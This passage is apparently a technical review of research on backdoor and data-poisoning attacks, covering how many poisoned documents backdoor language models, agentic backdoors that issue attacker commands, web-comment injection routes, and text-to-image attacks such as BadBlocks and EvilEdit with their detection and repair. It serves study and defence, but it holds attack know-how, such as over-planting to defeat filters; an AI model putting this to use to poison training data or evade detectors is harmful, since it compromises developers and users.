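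The backdoor was the gibberish attack again. To measure success, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success, because the text was then noticeably garbled. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Large and small models also learned the backdoor after training on a similar number of poisoned documents, most clearly in the runs with 500.

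An average increase in perplexity isn't a success rate. "Near-constant" is also less precise than it sounds. Every model needed somewhere between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, so the number could differ between models by a factor of up to 2.5. This is small compared with the 43-fold difference in dataset size.

Model size is a possible confounder. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which could compensate for the extra clean data they train on. The runs with half and double the data partly address this because they change the amount of data without changing the model, but they cover only a fourfold range.

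### What a fixed count does to the poison rate

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of each dataset this is, and how many documents an attacker would need to match the share in the smallest dataset.

| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.007% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, half the usual data | 6 billion | 0.007% | 250 |
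| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 500 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 1,700 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 5,800 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 10,800 |

The same 250 documents make up about one forty-third as large a share of 260 billion tokens as of 6 billion. A reader who took their share of the smaller dataset, 0.007%, as the requirement would conclude that an attacker needs nearly 11,000 documents to poison the largest model, when 250 were enough. Poison rates can therefore make attacks on large models look much harder than they are. Souly and colleagues argue that such attacks get easier as datasets grow, because attackers have more places to plant the same number of documents.

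Poison is also hard to find by inspection when it makes up a small share of the data. Assuming that documents in the largest dataset average 1,000 tokens, the dataset contains 260 million documents, and about one in a million is poisoned. Someone who read a million documents at random would have a 62% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. An automatic filter that wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean documents would flag 260,000 of them, so almost all its warnings would be false.

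False positives matter less here than for a detector of backdoored models, because the developer can discard every flagged document and lose only 0.1% of the data. The amount of poison that gets through matters more. In these experiments, a filter that caught 60% of the poison would have left 100 of the 250 documents, too few for the attack to work. An attacker who expected such a filter could plant 625 documents so that 250 remained.

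The poison rate may still be the right measure of harm to normal output. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared models pretrained on partly corrupted text with clean models trained for the same time. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text roughly followed

Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

where ε is the poison rate, and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. They prove that a would normally be 2 if the loss changed smoothly with the poison rate near a well-defined optimum, but their measured values were not whole numbers. The experiments had no trigger and used more poison than backdoor studies do. If the law also holds at tiny rates, a fixed number of documents does less harm to normal output as the dataset grows. An attacker could then get the same success from a larger model with less damage and less poison for an inspector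 to find, so the conflict between success and stealth would become weaker with scale.

### Why the share might not matter for a text trigger

A faint trigger in a diffusion model's noise needs a certain poison rate because noise containing the trigger could also be ordinary noise. But if a language model's trigger is a rare string that no clean document contains, clean documents don't train the model to continue it with normal text, so adding more of them changes little. This fits the earlier theoretical result that a trigger of any strength works if it lies in a direction in which clean data don't vary.

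Souly and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is right, their result may not apply to faint image triggers. TooBad, for example, did better at a higher poison rate even when the number of poisoned exposures was the same.

### Ratio, order and further clean training

Souly and colleagues ran smaller experiments on Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model whose developers published saved copies from throughout its pretraining. They resumed training from the halfway point, with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, to insert a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. At every rate, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed.

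When each batch contained more poisoned examples, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to take a certain number of gradient steps on poisoned data, and a batch gives only one step however many poisoned examples it contains. Spreading the poisoned examples over more batches helped the attacker here, even though the clean batches in between could have undone some of the learning.

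The stage of pretraining made little difference to how quickly the model learned the backdoor. Souly and colleagues added poison after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the 143,000 batches, using the same learning rate each time. In all three cases, four fully poisoned batches, or about 4,100 examples, were enough for a high success rate. This is far more than 250, perhaps partly because the poisoned examples were densely packed.

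Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. In three models that all started with success rates near 100%, the decline depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in, but Souly and colleagues don't think three cases are enough to establish a rule. In another test, the model at first also switched language in response to phrases that resembled the trigger. A little clean training largely stopped these accidental switches, while the real trigger lost its effect more slowly.

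These results change what training time means as a criterion. Pretraining is usually a single pass over the data, so the number of poisoned exposures equals the number of poisoned documents. A longer run on more data needn't weaken the backdoor if the poison is spread throughout. Training after the last poisoned document is more likely to do so.

#### Fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the dataset. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. However, every dataset had equal numbers of poisoned examples and refusals of harmful requests without the trigger, and only the amount of harmless chat varied. Adding more refusals might have had a different effect.

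The test of the language-switching backdoor on GPT-3.5 Turbo avoids this problem, because its clean examples were ordinary questions with English answers. Attack success exceeded 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. At the smallest dataset size, raising the learning rate sixteenfold reduced the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

The order of poisoned and clean examples mattered more than in pretraining. With Llama, poison mixed throughout the data worked best. Poison at the start mostly failed, because the clean examples that followed removed the backdoor. Poison at the end worked with 100 or more examples if the learning rate was constant, but not if it had fallen almost to zero by then.

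### Different behaviours need different amounts

Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the main finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Producing gibberish is about the simplest possible target. A more complicated behaviour could need many more documents, even if the number still doesn't depend on dataset size.

In *SilentCall*'s 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, no backdoor reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples were nearly half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, and the share of poison didn't predict which runs would succeed. The backdoor, a hidden call to a software tool, needed roughly ten times as many examples as the switch to German, though the model and training settings also differed. The number of clean examples varied only fourfold,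 so these runs test dilution over a narrower range than Souly and colleagues' experiments.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, provide evidence from an attack without a trigger. They pretrained models on repeated claims that one brand was better than another, then measured how much more often the models preferred the promoted brand. They report poison rates rather than amounts, but they trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the amount of poison is roughly the poison rate times 40 times the number of parameters.

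| Poisoned tokens, approximately | Model | Poison rate | Increase in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million parameters | 0.001% | 3.0 points |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points |
| 280,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 points |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 points |
| 28 million | 709 million | 0.1% | 20.7 points |

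Similar amounts of poison had similar effects, even where the rates differed by a factor of ten. At a rate of 0.001%, the effect was almost four times as large in the larger model, which had processed 11 times as much poison. These figures were measured before post-training, which changed the results considerably.

### What survives post-training

Souly and colleagues didn't put their 72 models through post-training, and say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack. They tried a simple substitute for safety training on the language-switching models, teaching them to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. Zhang and colleagues found earlier that their gibberish backdoor survived post-training but a backdoor for harmful requests did not.

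Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor, which makes an agent issue the attacker's command to a computer. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned data, then post-trained them as agents on clean data. At a 0.1% poison rate, with ordinary-looking file paths as the trigger, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts, and in 50.9% of attempts overall. With a rare string as the trigger, the figures were 10.5% and 1.8%. Performance on clean inputs was about the same as an unpoisoned model's.

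A 0.1% rate here means about 500,000 documents. The next table gives the results with fewer documents and the rare string, again counting an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts succeeds. Each result is from a single run.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | not reported |
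| 2,500 | 0.1% | not reported | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

With file paths as the trigger, 250 documents also gave a 0% success rate at all three model sizes. Hu and colleagues emphasise that the backdoor persists with only 2,500 documents, but it worked at least once in 32 attempts on just 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of individual attempts. An attacker could hardly rely on it, although even a rare success could compromise somebody's computer.

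Neither the number of poisoned documents nor the poison rate predicts the results with 50,000 documents. Chance may explain much of this, because three runs of the middle-sized model at a 0.1% poison rate ranged from 0.3% to 9.4% with the same trigger. The documents were also only about 200 tokens long, much shorter than Souly and colleagues', so 2,500 of them contain about as much text as 250 of the longer ones. It isn't clear whether documents or tokens are the better unit for measuring the amount of poison.

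The two 2026 studies also found opposite effects of model size. Hu and colleagues found that success after post-training rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% with the file paths. Graf and colleagues found that the smallest model kept about 40% of its brand preference after instruction tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%. One possible reason is that ordinary post-training examples can correct a general preference but seldom contain a backdoor's trigger. The studies also used models of different sizes, and Graf and colleagues' largest had only 1.3 billion parameters.

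### Getting documents into a real corpus

Souly and colleagues put the poison directly into the dataset. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text posted in public comment sections would end up in a training dataset. They found comments on 3.4% of a sample of web pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those survived the filters used to build an open dataset. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 0.13% per page, so an attacker who tried pages at random would need roughly 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents into the dataset. Graf and colleagues estimate 100,000 to 1 million attempts and consider this feasible with automated posting.

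Most of those attempts would fail because the page had no comments, so the number of comments posted would be closer to 6,000. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, and their estimate doesn't fully account for moderators or bot protections. Other developers' filters may also remove more or less.

The estimate of 250 documents may not apply to comments. Graf and colleagues' comments averaged 38 words and appeared on other people's pages, while Souly and colleagues' documents were much longer and contained long stretches of gibberish. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of the claims about brands.

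## Text-to-image models changed with little training or poisoned data

An attacker who already has a text-to-image model can plant a backdoor without retraining the whole model on a poisoned dataset. Sometimes the attacker only needs to train a small part of the model, teach it one new word from a few pictures, or change some of its parameters directly. These attacks help show whether the conflict among the four criteria comes from backdoors themselves or from planting them by poisoning.

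The cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion's image network connect the words of the prompt with parts of the picture. To plant a backdoor, an attacker may only need to change that connection for one word or phrase.

### BadBlocks: training 2% of the model

In *BadBlocks*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small section of the image network and left everything else unchanged. They compared the resources needed for this attack and three older ones, using 20,000 training examples and an Nvidia A40 graphics processor.

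| Attack | Parameters trained | Memory | Time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadBlocks | 18 million (1.7%) | 5.6 GB | 1.4 hours |
| Rickrolling | 123 million (12%) | 7.0 GB | 3.2 hours |
| BadT2I | 859 million (81%) | 18.5 GB | 7.5 hours |
| VillanDiffusion | 1,066 million (100%) | 21.4 GB | 9.5 hours |

BadBlocks needs 30% of the memory and 19% of the time that BadT2I needs, because BadT2I trains the whole image network. Its lower memory use lets BadBlocks run on an ordinary 12 GB graphics card.

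The time saving is less certain. In an appendix, the paper compares BadBlocks with what appears to be training of the whole image network, and BadBlocks takes about half as long, not a fifth. BadBlocks also isn't especially fast compared with other attacks. The main experiments ran for five epochs, which would take seven hours at the speed in the table, whereas Lin and colleagues ran the whole Rickrolling attack in under five minutes.

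BadBlocks worked on all three models tested:

| Model | Attack success | FID, clean | FID, backdoored | SSIM with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 99.95% | 17.98 | 18.78 | 0.69 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 99.82% | 24.74 | 22.23 | 0.71 |
| Realistic Vision 4.0 | 99.97% | 19.97 | 19.37 | 0.81 |

Normal images kept their quality. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the FID rose by about 4%, compared with 73% when the attack trained the whole image network at the same poison rate. However, a success rate of nearly 100% came with an average SSIM of only 0.69. BadDiffusion's good copies had SSIMs above 0.9, so the successes must include some fairly rough copies.

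BadBlocks saves computing power, but it still needs poisoned data and may not need less of it. At poison rates below 10% (2,000 examples in a dataset of 20,000), the model produced backdoor images but couldn't reproduce high-resolution targets. Pan, Chen and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of such a small section of the model.

Training more of the network didn't reliably strengthen the backdoor. Training too many blocks could even make it harder to activate.

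### A few pictures, or none

Two attacks from 2024 had already reduced the training or poisoned data needed much further. In *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues used personalisation techniques to plant a backdoor with four to six pictures that didn't match their words. In one example, the phrase "beautiful car" produced a particular dog, while "car" and "beautiful" kept their normal meanings.

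One version of the attack uses Textual Inversion, which adds the trigger to the model's dictionary as a new word without changing the image network. This version succeeded 99.3% of the time, compared with 69.4% for BadT2I. The other version uses DreamBooth, which retrains the image network to give existing words a new meaning.

The attack uses few poisoned pictures but repeats them many times during training. With the paper's settings, the new-word version used four to six pictures and processed about 8,000 in total, counting repeats, so it repeated each one at least 1,300 times.

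Huang and colleagues also varied how many of six training pictures showed the target, a dog. The rest showed an ordinary car or fridge, matching the noun in the trigger.

| Target pictures out of six | New word, "car" | New word, "fridge" | DreamBooth, "car" | DreamBooth, "fridge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 75% | 49% | 0% | 60% |
| 4 | 73% | 77% | 3% | 100% |
| 5 | 98% | 99% | 15% | 100% |
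| 6 | 100% | 100% | 77% | 100% |

The attack's apparent need for at least 50% poison can't be compared directly with BadDiffusion's 10%, because the two percentages mean different things. Here every picture came with the trigger, so the pictures of cars and fridges directly contradicted the backdoor, whereas clean examples in an ordinary poisoned dataset don't contain the trigger.

*EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses no pictures or training. It calculates new values for some of the cross-attention parameters so that the model treats the trigger phrase as if it were the target, while keeping those values close to the old ones. The attack changes 2.2% of the image network's parameters and takes about a second. In the paper's tests, it succeeded 100% of the time and raised the FID only from 16.16 to 16.29. BadT2I took 12 hours in the same tests and succeeded 47.5% of the time.

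EvilEdit's 100% success rate comes from 1,000 images generated from a single prompt, "a photo of a beautiful cat", with a zebra as the target. Lin and colleagues and *Backdoor Sentinel* tested it with other triggers and more varied prompts and found success rates of 37% to 61%, so the original test probably overstates how often EvilEdit would work in ordinary use.

The later *REDEditing* (2025) also plants its backdoor by editing the model. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) treats a backdoor as a lightweight edit that changes cross-attention only when the prompt has a certain meaning. *STEDiff* argues that much of the fine-tuning in earlier attacks is redundant.

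### What happens to the four criteria

EvilEdit uses no dataset, so it has no meaningful poison rate. Listing it at 0% in a chart, ahead of TooBad's 0.2%, would not show how easily an outsider could poison a dataset. EvilEdit also needs almost no training time. The conflicts involving poison rate and training time therefore arise from poisoning, not from backdoors in general.

In a poisoned dataset, the poison rate sets the balance between the backdoor and the model's normal output. In EvilEdit, a similar balance depends on how strongly the calculation keeps the parameters near their old values. When Wang, Guo and colleagues made this constraint very weak, the model became useless for normal prompts, although attack success changed relatively little. At their default setting, the backdoor worked with hardly any damage to normal output.

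Each backdoor added to a model also moved its normal images further from the originals, although the average success rate with five backdoors was still 99.5%. Wang, Guo and colleagues expect that enough backdoors would make the model unusable.

### Damage to other prompts

Without a safeguard, EvilEdit can change the meaning of individual words in the trigger. When the trigger was "beautiful cat" and the target was a gun, "cat" or "beautiful" alone could set off the backdoor. The safeguard is a requirement in the calculation that those words keep their meanings. It doesn't cover related words outside the trigger, such as "kitten". The FID might not reveal a change in their meanings, because few of the 10,000 random captions used to calculate it would mention a kitten.

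The DreamBooth version of the personalisation attack does more obvious damage than the new-word version, and anybody who used the model for a few minutes would notice. Huang and colleagues tested ten backdoored models of each version by asking for seven ordinary objects. After the new-word attack, the models drew the right object at least 99% of the time on average. After the DreamBooth attack, the averages ranged from 6% for fridges to 54% for cans and dogs. One model, with a backdoor for a drinks can, drew a clock only 2% of the time when asked for one.

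The new-word version can also produce images that reveal the attack. After a model learned the trigger "[V]" from pictures of a particular can, it drew cars with the can's texture when given the prompt "[V] car". A trigger made of two familiar words avoided this problem. However, in Lin and colleagues' tests, images from the new-word attack usually left out what the rest of the prompt described, which a user might also notice.

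### Detection and repair

Wang and colleagues built Backdoor Sentinel to detect sudden jumps during generation, but it had limited success against attacks that need less training or poisoned data. The table shows AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | EvilEdit, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | DreamBooth, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | EvilEdit, SDXL | DreamBooth, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor Sentinel | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
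| NaviT2I | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| UFID | 0.50 | 0.71 | not tested | not tested |
| T2IShield, two versions | 0.54, 0.50 | 0.56, 0.69 | not tested | not tested |

Backdoor Sentinel detected EvilEdit with 66.4% accuracy and DreamBooth with 67.7% on the larger SDXL, where guessing would give 50%. Its AUROC was about 0.96 against the two BadT2I attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Backdoor Sentinel scored almost the same on Stable Diffusion 1.4 against DreamBooth, which retrains the whole image network, and EvilEdit, which changes about a fiftieth of it, so changing few parameters doesn't seem to be what protects these attacks. The type of target may matter more. Both attacks replace a dog with another animal or a toy, which probably disturbs generation less than pasting a patch into the picture, as BadT2I does.

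#### Does BadBlocks escape detection?

Wang and colleagues didn't test BadBlocks, but Pan, Chen and colleagues tested it against T2IShield and report that it evaded detection. T2IShield compares maps of how strongly each word influences each part of the picture, and a trigger tends to make these maps unusually alike. The version in their test averages the maps over all the blocks, so if only one block in ten is abnormal, the abnormality shrinks to a tenth of its size. A detector that checked each block separately might avoid this weakness.

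This version of T2IShield is easy to evade. In the *Backdoor Sentinel* experiments, its AUROC was between 0.42 and 0.56 for four of the five attacks, so it was hardly better than guessing even when the attacker had trained the whole image network. Pan, Chen and colleagues claim that BadBlocks evades the most advanced defences, but supporting that claim would require tests against stronger detectors.

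They also argue that BadBlocks is hard to find by inspecting parameters, because it keeps them closer to the clean model's. That may be true if the defender has only the suspect model. But Stable Diffusion's original parameters are public, so a defender could compare the two files and see that only one small section had changed. The same comparison would reveal EvilEdit's changes to the cross-attention layers. It would show where to look for a backdoor but wouldn't prove that there was one, because harmless fine-tuning can also be confined to a few layers.

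#### Removing the backdoor

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove EvilEdit's backdoor. Wang, Guo and colleagues trained a backdoored model further on captioned Pokémon pictures, as a user might. After 1,500 steps, the attack still succeeded up to 80% of the time according to their results section, or up to 90% according to their introduction. The Pokémon pictures had nothing to do with the trigger, so little in this training would change how the model responds to it.

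Repair is much faster if the defender has caught a prompt containing the trigger. Wang and colleagues generated variations on one such prompt and used pictures from a clean model to show the backdoored one what it should have drawn. Fifty training steps, which took about three minutes, were enough:

| Attack | Success before repair | Success after | FID on normal prompts, before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
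| EvilEdit | 46.8% | 4% | 36.3 | 44.4 |
| DreamBooth | 92.9% | 2% | 54.8 | 35.1 |

The FID here compares the model's pictures with a clean model's. Repair made normal images somewhat worse after EvilEdit but better after DreamBooth, which had damaged them more. An older method, UCE, tries to erase the trigger's meaning but doesn't restore the meaning that the attack overwrote. It reduced EvilEdit's success to 0.6% but raised the FID to 112, and it hardly affected the DreamBooth backdoor.

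### Why these attacks don't help a data contributor

All three attacks assume that the attacker controls the model. EvilEdit needs direct access to the parameters. BadBlocks uses the ordinary training loss, but whoever runs the training must also choose which parts of the network to train. Someone who can only put pictures or captions on the web can't make that choice.

The personalisation attack comes closest to one that a contributor could carry out, because a user might personalise a model with someone else's pictures. But the contributor would have to supply most or all of the roughly six pictures, and a user who looked at them would see that the "car" was a dog.

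A one-second attack mainly helps a publisher put backdoors into many models, or into each new release. Wang, Guo and colleagues imagine an attacker who uploads an altered copy of a popular model under a name that looks almost like the original publisher's. A user can guard against this by checking the publisher's name and comparing the file's cryptographic fingerprint with the official one, because any edit to the file would change its fingerprint.
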